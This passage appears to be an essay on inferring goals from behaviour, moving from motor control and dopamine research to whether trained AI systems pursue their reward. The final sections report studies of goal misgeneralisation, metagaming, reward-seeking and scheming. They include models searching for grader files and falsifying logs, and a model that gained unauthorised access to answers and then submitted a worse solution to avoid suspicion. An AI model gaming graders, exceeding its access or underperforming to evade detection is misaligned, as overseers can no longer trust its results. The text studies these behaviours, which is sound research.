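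Harris and Wolpert computed the movement with the smallest variance around its end point. For a 10-degree eye movement lasting 50 milliseconds, they compared it with one that switches abruptly between full acceleration and full braking. Both reached the target in the same time, but the smoother one ended more accurately. The theory also reproduced several known regularities:

| Regularity | Observed | Predicted |
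|---|---|---|
| Speed over time in eye movements | Symmetrical up to about 30 degrees, then a longer slowing phase | The same |
| Time needed to reach a target (Fitts's law) | Grows with the logarithm of distance divided by target width | The same |
| Hand speed when drawing curves | Proportional to the radius of curvature to the power 1/3 | Power of 0.32 |

Halving or doubling the arm's inertia, friction or muscle response times hardly changed the predicted speed curve. This makes the fit more convincing, because adjusting those numbers could not have produced it. The theory also predicted the paths that people's hands take around an obstacle.

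This result means that someone who infers a cost from movement can get it wrong if they don't know about the noise. In the earlier example of a heating unit whose noise variance was $u^2$, equal weights on error and effort gave a gain of 0.414. An observer who didn't know about this noise would put 0.414 into the formula for the ratio of the weights, get 3.4 instead of 1, and conclude that the owner minds effort more than three times as much as they do.

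### Correcting only what matters

People reach the same goal again and again without repeating the same movement. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) explains both the consistent success and the varied movement with one controller. The controller corrects only deviations that interfere with the task, a rule Todorov and Jordan (2002) state in a companion paper, *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*.

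Suppose two fingers press on a scale, and only their total force counts. Each force drifts at random, and the cost at each step is the squared error in the total plus twice the sum of the squared corrections. If one finger presses 1 unit too hard, the best controller reduces both forces by 0.31, because splitting the correction has a lower cost than making it with one finger. If one finger presses 1 unit too hard and the other 1 unit too softly, the controller does nothing. The total therefore stays close to its target while the difference between the fingers drifts. With equal random drifts, the variance of the difference after 100 steps would be about 85 times that of the total.

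A controller that kept each finger at a planned force would correct both kinds of error equally. The pattern of variation is therefore evidence about the goal. An experimenter can look for the combination of movements that varies least and infer that the person is trying to control it. However, a person may also leave an error alone because they can't feel it or their muscles can't correct it, so the experimenter has to rule out these explanations first.

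### Measuring the cost of a missed target

Konrad Körding and Wolpert went further in 2004 and measured how much people mind errors of different sizes. Their method uses lopsided errors. Suppose a cursor lands 1 centimetre to the left of where a person aims 80% of the time, and 4 centimetres to the right the other 20%. The average error is zero, but where the person should aim depends on the cost of a miss:

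| Cost of an error $e$ | Best aim |
|---|---|
| $e^2$ | At the target |
| $\lvert e\rvert^{1.7}$ | 0.4 cm to the right |
| $\lvert e\rvert$ | 1 cm to the right |

With a squared cost, rare large misses count enough to balance the common small ones. With a lower power, large misses count for less, so the person does better to keep the common misses small. Körding and Wolpert inferred the cost by changing how lopsided the errors were and measuring where people aimed. It was close to quadratic for small errors and grew more slowly for large ones. A power of 1.67 fitted well, which makes an error twice as large about 3.2 times as bad, compared with 4 times under a squared cost. An "inverted Gaussian", which flattens out so that all misses beyond some distance are about equally bad, also fitted.

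The two curves differ most for large errors, which were rare in that experiment. Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, therefore repeated it with a much noisier task. Twenty-four people moved a cursor by tensing the muscles of one forearm, while electrodes on the skin recorded the muscle signals. They followed a slowly moving wave on a large screen for twelve blocks of 30 trials. In ten blocks, the program added skewed random errors to the cursor's position.

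| | Körding and Wolpert | Sensinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error without added noise | 0.025 cm | 0.75 to 1.13 cm |
| Best-fitting power | 1.67 | 1.69 |
| Best-fitting width of the inverted Gaussian | 2.0 cm | 17.3 cm |

Only the power, not the width, carried over to the new task, so Sensinger and colleagues conclude that the power function is the better description. They call their task two orders of magnitude noisier, but their own figures give a factor of 30 to 45. The comparison is slightly biased towards the power function, because a power has no units. If people judged each error relative to the errors they were used to, the width of the inverted Gaussian would grow with the noise and the power would stay the same. The experiment supports a power of about 1.7 rather than 2, but it does not show whether a 3-centimetre miss feels equally bad in both tasks. The instructions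 may also matter, because Sensinger and colleagues asked people to keep the cursor on the wave "on average", which is the behaviour that minimises a squared cost.

Other results fit optimal control less well. In one reaching task, a reflex made people's movements less accurate, and more so in some directions than in others. People allowed for the overall loss of accuracy but not for its direction, so they were not planning with an accurate estimate of the noise in their movements. *Target Uncertainty Mediates Sensorimotor Error Correction* reports that people did not aim as they would have if they cared only about ending near the target, which was the stated goal. Its model therefore adds a cost for adjusting a movement after it has been planned. That may be right, since replanning takes effort. But a limited ability to correct errors would look the same in these data as an extra cost, which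 is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* separates the cost people minimise when they see the size of their error from the cost they minimise when they learn only whether they succeeded. If the two differ, a miss has no single cost, because its cost depends on the feedback people receive.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

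Recording from the brain might seem to offer a way round these ambiguities. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave like a quantity from reinforcement learning, the *reward prediction error*:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

It is the reward just received plus the value of the new state, minus the value the animal had expected. A learning program uses it to correct its value estimates. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows shortly afterwards. Ignoring the discount, the errors are:

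| Trial | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | +1 |
| After training | +1 | 0 |
| After training, juice withheld | +1 | −1 |

Dopamine neurons follow the same pattern. They fire more at unexpected juice, but once a light has come to predict the juice, they fire more at the light instead. They briefly stop firing when expected juice doesn't arrive. Fully expected juice produces no response however good it tastes, so the signal is neither reward nor pleasure. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) is one of many papers that match a model's errors to recordings from standard experiments of this kind.

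Their model consists of many small learners, each with its own discount factor. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward after $t$ steps is $\int_0^1 \gamma^t\,d\gamma = 1/(1+t)$. This *hyperbolic* discounting causes preferences to change with delay. A reward of 1 now is preferred to a reward of 1.5 after one step, which is worth only 0.75. But if both are delayed by ten more steps, they are worth about 0.09 and 0.125, so the larger reward is preferred. An observer could not explain both choices with one discount factor, even though each learner is consistent.

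Even a perfect recording of the prediction error $\delta$ would leave the reward ambiguous. If shaping with a potential $\Phi$ changes the reward to $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the value of each state changes to $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. The $\Phi$ terms then cancel in the formula for $\delta$, so $\delta$ stays the same. An animal that finds approaching the juice rewarding in itself could therefore have the same prediction errors as one that cares only about drinking it.

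In 2020, Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons jointly encode the whole distribution of rewards. Suppose a juice reward is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance. If a neuron weights positive and negative errors equally, its prediction settles at 5. If it gives positive errors three times the weight, its prediction settles at 7.5, where the weighted errors balance on average. If it gives negative errors three times the weight, its prediction settles at 2.5. A reward of 6 then produces a positive error in two of the neurons and a negative error in the third. If the juice were always worth 5, all three predictions would settle at 5, so the spread of the predictions reflects the spread of the rewards.

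*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* lists the evidence from that work. Dopamine neurons differ in the size of reward at which their response switches from negative to positive, and in how they weight the two kinds of error. These differences are correlated, as the theory requires, and researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the recordings. The origin of the unequal weights is not clear from the data, but the paper suggests that they could arise from how each neuron scales its response to reward.

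*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* later found the same coding in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in decisions. Neurons there also differed in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises, a prediction that, according to the paper, nobody had tested before. The paper also notes that the theory does not explain all the variety among these neurons. It is also unclear how the brain computes the errors. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* compares two possibilities for a pair of pathways, one learning mainly from good surprises and the other mainly from bad ones. The brain might combine their values before computing a single error, or compute a separate error for each.

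Some researchers reject the framework. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued that dopamine instead helps an animal look back from a reward to find its likely causes. The pattern in the table is well established, but researchers disagree about which computation produces it. None of these accounts specifies what an animal counts as rewarding.

### Utilities fitted to language models

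Researchers have also fitted utilities to AI systems. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, presents language models with pairs of outcomes, asks which they prefer, and tests whether one utility function can account for the answers. The fitted model is *Thurstonian*, which means that each outcome has a normally distributed utility with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

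$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $A$ 84% of the time. As with $\beta$, multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number does not change the choice probabilities.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities matched larger models' answers better, and concluded that language models develop increasingly coherent value systems as they become more capable. They recommend studying and adjusting these utilities directly, since changing only a model's outward behaviour may not be enough. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the method to preferences about education, and treats their result as a serious challenge to the view that language models only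 reflect biases in their training data.

A good fit shows that the answers are consistent with each other, since no utility function can fit a cycle of preferences. But answers that are consistent for one form of question can change with another. Suppose a model picks $A$ over $B$ 84% of the time when asked which outcome is better, but 30% of the time when asked which one it would bring about. Each set of answers could fit its own utility function perfectly, and the two functions would rank $A$ and $B$ in opposite orders.

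Averaging can hide such effects. If the experimenter shows two outcomes in both orders, a model that always picks the first one will choose each outcome half the time. The fit will then make the model look indifferent between the outcomes, even though its choices didn't depend on what they were.

Critics have found that a question's wording and format affect language models' answers. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reported that models' answers to questions about cultural values were highly unstable when the format changed. This is a reason to doubt utilities fitted to a single format, though it does not rule out stable preferences on some subjects. I would want to see utilities fitted to one set of wordings predict the answers to another before calling them values. Applying the method to a new subject, such as education, is useful but does not test this.

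*Utility Engineering* includes a demanding check of whether the fitted utilities have the expected-utility property. Suppose the fit gives three certain outcomes utilities of 2, 0.5 and 0. A coin toss between the best and the worst should then have a utility of 1, and the model should usually prefer the toss to the middle outcome. If it doesn't, the fitted numbers may still summarise its choices between certain outcomes, but they are not utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

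### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

The coin-toss check is an example of a general test, in which an observer fits an objective in one situation, changes the options, the dynamics or the noise, and predicts the new behaviour without refitting. The prediction should hold if the agent is really pursuing that objective, but it will usually fail if the objective merely summarises old behaviour.

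The one-room problem shows how much this can reveal. Suppose a person controls the heating unit by hand and always corrects 61.8% of the error. They may be balancing error against effort, with equal weights. They may not mind effort at all, but hold back because each change in temperature has an unpredictable part, with a variance of 0.618 times the square of the change. Or they may have learned a habit and have no objective. All three explanations fit the existing data exactly, but they predict different gains in new conditions:

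| Explanation | Original unit | Unit twice as strong | Unit with no unpredictable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balances error and effort | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Minimises error, allowing for noise | 0.62 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Follows a habit | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Two short experiments therefore separate explanations that no amount of data from the original unit could.

The person needs time to learn the new conditions, or all their behaviour will look like habit. In one experiment, people reached for a target in the dark while sitting on a slowly rotating turntable. At first, the rotation pushed their hands well off course. After 40 reaches, their hands followed almost the same path at almost the same speed as before the rotation, which meant that they had changed the commands to their muscles, as the theories of optimal movement predict. When the rotation stopped, their hands went off course in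 the opposite direction.

A failed prediction does not show which part of the explanation was wrong. The people who ignored the direction of their own noise may have had the right goal and a poor model of their movements. An experimenter can check this by measuring what people believe about the noise, for example by asking them to bet on where their next reach will land.

Even someone who has always predicted the tenant's behaviour correctly cannot tell whether the tenant wants 20 degrees, or wants any temperature but 20 and always picks the worst plan for getting it, because the behaviour would be identical with any heater in any weather. The difference doesn't matter for prediction alone, but the designer of a machine meant to help the tenant has to assume the tenant has some degree of competence, and should state that assumption.

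## Judging whether a trained system pursues its reward

Developers who train a system know its reward function, so they do not have to infer it from behaviour. They may still not know the system's goal, because the reward is part of the training process and the finished system may contain no trace of it.

### Where the objective acts

The controllers in earlier sections use their objectives at different times. LQR software uses the cost to compute a gain of 0.618, and the running controller only multiplies the temperature error by this gain. A predictive controller replans at every step, so it evaluates its cost as it runs. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the policy during training. Developers then usually freeze the policy and run it without the reward.

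| Controller | When it uses the objective | Effect of changing the objective after installation |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | Before it runs | None until an engineer recomputes the gain |
| Predictive controller | At every step | The next plan changes |
| Policy from reinforcement learning | During training | None until someone resumes training |

If the room's owner doubles the penalty on effort to save fuel, the predictive controller heats less from the next hour. The other two behave as before. Q-learning is an intermediate case because the running program compares estimates of the return, but those estimates were stored during training and do not change with the reward unless learning continues.

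### How reward changes a policy

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest method for training a policy directly. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$. The program tries an action $a$ in state $s$, observes the return $G$, and makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the action just taken, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The return multiplies the gradient, so it sets the size of the change and, through its sign, whether the action becomes more or less likely. For a single choice, the average update points towards a higher expected return:

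$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_a G(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,G(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

Take the on/off heater at 19 degrees with two hours left, where heating returns −1.5 and not heating returns −3. Let the policy have one parameter, with a probability of heating of $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient is then $1-p$ for "on" and $-p$ for "off". Starting from $\theta = 0$, with a learning rate of 0.2, the updates are:

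| Action tried | Return | Change in $\theta$ | Change if the average return is subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | −1.5 | −0.15 | +0.075 |
| Off | −3 | +0.30 | +0.075 |
| Average | −2.25 | +0.075 | +0.075 |

Both returns are negative, so trying "on" makes heating less likely, even though it is the better action. Trying "off" makes heating more likely by twice as much, so the average update still makes heating more likely. Most current methods subtract an average return before updating, which leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates vary less.

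In general, the average change in $\theta$ is $\alpha\,p(1-p)(G_{\text{on}} - G_{\text{off}})$. Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 10 and 8.5 would have the same average effect as any other pair with that difference. When training stops, only $\theta$ remains. If $\theta$ has reached 4, the policy heats 98% of the time, and would keep doing so even if someone reversed the sign of every reward.

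### Why a correct reward can train the wrong goal

An update strengthens whatever in the policy made the rewarded action more likely. If two features of the world always occur together during training, updates strengthen the policy's response to both.

A hypothetical robot comes to a junction where its charger is always down the corridor with red walls. Its log-odds of turning left are $\theta_1 c + \theta_2 w$, where $c$ is 1 if the charger is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and $w$ is 3 if the red walls are on the left and −3 if they are on the right. The values for $w$ are larger because the walls fill more of the camera image, so every update changes $\theta_2$ by three times as much as $\theta_1$. When the robot turns towards the charger 98% of the time, its parameters are about 0.4 and 1.2. If someone then repaints the building so that the charger is on the left and the red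 walls are on the right, the log-odds of turning left are $0.4 - 3.6 = -3.2$. The robot now follows the red walls 96% of the time, even though the reward for reaching the charger was correct throughout.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a similar example with red doors and ask what happens if the trained network can plan. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, a predictive controller is an optimiser and an LQR controller is not. A bottle cap is not an optimiser either, although someone optimised its shape to keep water in.

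If a trained network does search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*, as opposed to the *base objective* used in training. The mesa-objective is whatever internal objective happened to produce good scores, not one that anybody wrote, and it may differ from the base objective in situations that training did not include. They use *behavioural objective* for what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave as a bottle cap does.

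Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who often choose not to have children. They do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and in 2019 they wrote that the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood. The robot at the junction, which has two parameters and does no planning, shows that a system can have the wrong goal without being a mesa-optimiser.

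### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this failure in trained neural networks. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but seems to pursue a different goal.

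The agent consisted of a policy and a *critic*, which estimates the return from each state and guides the policy's training. The experimenters compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different parts of the levels. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no significant difference to them.

The experimenters then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. If its goal had been to reach the wall, it should have stopped there. It went through in all 114 runs that reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The policy had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall, so two networks trained on the same reward had learned different proxies.

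Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that if coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent could find them anywhere in the level during testing. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end later learned to go for the coin by practising on the new levels without reward.

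More varied training is therefore an effective remedy if the designer knows what to vary. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish between finding yellow things and finding lines, because both had always earned the same amount.

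A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, though half were useless. Collecting keys had been a good proxy for reward while keys were scarce, and it gave the agent more frequent signs of progress than opening chests did.

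These experiments show that an agent trained with a correct reward can learn the wrong goal. They do not show whether an agent could come to aim at the reward itself, because the screen contained no information about how the program computed the reward.

### The dispute over reward-seeking

Researchers disagree about whether a more capable system would aim at its reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this is unlikely for policies trained by methods such as REINFORCE. He defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. A cleaning robot would be a reward optimiser if it preferred pressing its own reward button to putting rubbish in the bin.

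Turner first argues that the updates strengthen computations the network is already performing. While the robot learns to tidy, its network is processing images of rubbish and bins, so those computations are strengthened. If nothing in the network represents the reward, the updates have no computation about reward to strengthen.

He also replies to the argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects agents with high rewards. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy assume that the agent tries every action, but a robot that has never pressed the button has never had pressing it reinforced. A robot that cared about tidying and understood its training would also have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train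 the robot to care about the button instead.

In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues the opposite. He thinks that once a system understands the world well enough, "choose whatever I expect to be rewarded" will tend to get more reward than "try to complete the task", so he expects training to favour it over time. He also considers the comparison with people weak evidence, because much more goes on in human brains than the pursuit of reward.

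The REINFORCE formula helps locate this disagreement if "aim at the task" and "aim at the score" are treated as two actions. If score and task always agree, both actions have the same return and training favors neither, as Turner argues. If each task is worth 1 and the scoring is wrong on 1% of tasks, aiming at the score has an average return 0.01 higher per task, which produces Christiano's gradual pressure. But a system that tries to guess what the scorer will reward can guess wrong, and if wrong guesses make it fail more than 1% of tasks, the advantage disappears.

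The effect of training also depends on how often the system uses a strategy at the start. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is a half and about 0.001 when $p$ is one in a thousand, so the same advantage produces an update about 250 times smaller for a strategy the system rarely uses. Real networks do not choose between two labelled strategies, but the calculation shows why it matters whether a system already reasons about reward when training begins.

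A language model can pursue its reward because its training text describes reinforcement learning. Turner later conceded on his website, TurnTrout, that he had not taken this into account in 2022. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it.

Turner also claims that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of what is good. Shaping supports this claim, since designers add shaping rewards only for their effect on learning. But a reward function can have both roles. A designer may write one to state a ranking of policies, and a training program can then use it to change a network. The function still expresses the designer's ranking when it is used this way, though training does not guarantee that the network adopts that ranking.

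### Evidence from language models

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined copies of the language model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task as presented. For example, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its code.

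Such reasoning about scoring became more common during training, in both engineering tasks and alignment tests. In one test it increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The model also searched more often for files that might contain a grader. However, in a test where it could falsify a survey about its own power-seeking, its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end of training as at the start. Frequent reasoning about scoring therefore does not show that scoring determines what a model does.

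Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models seek reward by changing the models' beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of each saved model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

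| Saved model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise more often in the second condition. The experimenters used documents because a model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a trap, as models did in some examples.

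They also ran comparisons on 14 sets of coding tasks, using matters of style such as the choice of quotation marks. On average, the tendency to follow the grader grew during training, though more on some tasks than on others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, which helps rule out the possibility that later models were simply more responsive to any document. In a separate test, a version of the model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

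This is good evidence that the late o3 model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader. But that was an intermediate model without safety training, so the result is only weak evidence of how often the released version behaves this way. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in this stage of training to 2.7% in the released version, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned better motives or learned not to write down its reasoning.

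Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, as evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts. OpenAI's researchers ran some of that study's tests on o3 and found no such misbehaviour. The results do not necessarily conflict, because successful reward hacking was very rare in the part of o3's training that the researchers examined.

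Some people doubt that these models are pursuing anything. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic objects that the definition of metagaming relies on an unexplained idea, "the narrative of the scenario". The critic also thinks that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, acts as if driven by an overpowering urge rather than by a goal such as satisfying a user or fooling a judge. A reply cites the experiment with invented documents. This is a reasonable answer for o3, because a fixed urge would not reverse when the model's beliefs about the grader did, but it does not settle what drives Claude Opus.

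None of this refutes Turner's prediction as he states it. He separates *reward optimisation*, in which a system values the reward signal itself, from *specification gaming*, in which it finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. His prediction would fail only if a system, after standard training and without instructions to maximise reward, chose reward without task completion more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tried to influence the reward signal. He points to an Anthropic experiment in which Claude could rewrite its own reward function and did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

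Breaking a promise to finish a task does not meet that standard. But Turner also wrote that nobody had data on reward optimisation without tampering, and Højmark and colleagues' results are relevant to that gap. The weaker finding still matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a system, because a system that follows the grader over its developers' wishes will fail wherever the grader is wrong, even if it never tampers with the reward function.

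### Different motives, same training score

In the *behavioural selection model*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, training keeps patterns of reasoning that lead to their own survival. Several motives can do that, and a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three. A *fitness-seeker* aims at being selected, or at something close to it such as reward. A *schemer* wants influence after deployment for some other purpose and scores well to get it. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower aims, such as flattering users, that happened to score well in training.

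All three can produce the same behaviour in training. The table adds a system that aims at the intended task and compares what each would do when the task and the score conflict.

| What drives the behaviour | If it expects to be scored | If it expects no scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The intended task | Does the task and loses the score | Does the task |
| The score | Does whatever it expects to score well | Hard to predict, because there is no score to aim at |
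| Influence after deployment | Does what scores well, as long as that helps it gain influence | Pursues its own purpose when it can |
| A collection of habits | Does what scored well in training, even if it no longer does | Follows the same habits |

The experiment with invented documents counts against the first and last rows as full explanations of the late o3 model, because the model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two middle rows. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that people who first saw o3's reasoning commonly took the model for a "reward-on-the-episode seeker" (the second row). To tell such a model from a schemer, a tester could convince it that a score will have no effect on its training or deployment. A reward-on-the-episode seeker would still pursue the score, but a schemer would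 have no reason to.

One incident shows why the distinction is needed. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic documented that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A system that wanted only the highest score on that task would have submitted the perfect solution. Avoiding detection could serve a later score or some other purpose, and a single case cannot show which.

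According to the follow-up, the selection model leaves out the effect of a system reflecting on its own motives, which might be the main influence. The follow-up also predicts that motives will change during deployment as systems gain memory and communicate with each other. The four rows are therefore hypotheses to test, and a real system may combine several of them.

### What counts as evidence of a system's goal

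A reward function describes how developers trained a system. Any claim about what the system is trying to do needs separate evidence. Developers rewarded the CoinRun agent for collecting coins, for example, but the agent was not trying to collect them. Three kinds of evidence can support a claim about what a system is trying to do.

**Behaviour outside the training conditions.** The tester separates the reward from something that always accompanied it in training and watches which of the two the system follows. One change is rarely enough. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing it, but the experimenters also had to open the wall to tell whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall. A capable system may also recognise an artificial test and adjust its behaviour. *From personas to intentions* warns that training can improve a model's results on alignment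 tests without changing its motives, so a tester should keep some test conditions out of training.

**Changes to the scoring.** If a system's behaviour changes when it learns that the scoring has changed, the behaviour depends on the score. The tester must make sure the system learns of the change, because altering the reward program has no effect on a frozen policy that has no information about it. The tester also needs a comparison with some other authority's preferences, as in the coding-style tests. Giving the system access to an editable reward function tests only for tampering. A system may leave the function alone because it doesn't pursue the score or because it predicts that tampering would be detected.

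Another way to judge is to inspect the system's internals. With the CoinRun agent, the experimenters could read the critic's estimates and trace which parts of the image raised them. The end wall raised the estimates at least as much as the coin did. Language models also write out reasoning, but TurnTrout lists four possible readings of a sentence such as "to get a higher reward, I should do this". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

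To judge whether a network pursues its reward, the tester has to alter the network's representation of the reward and see whether its behaviour changes, since a model can represent many things that do not affect its choices. If a model broke 87% of its promises both before and after its representation of the grader was suppressed, the grader would be a poor explanation of the broken promises, however often the model mentioned it.
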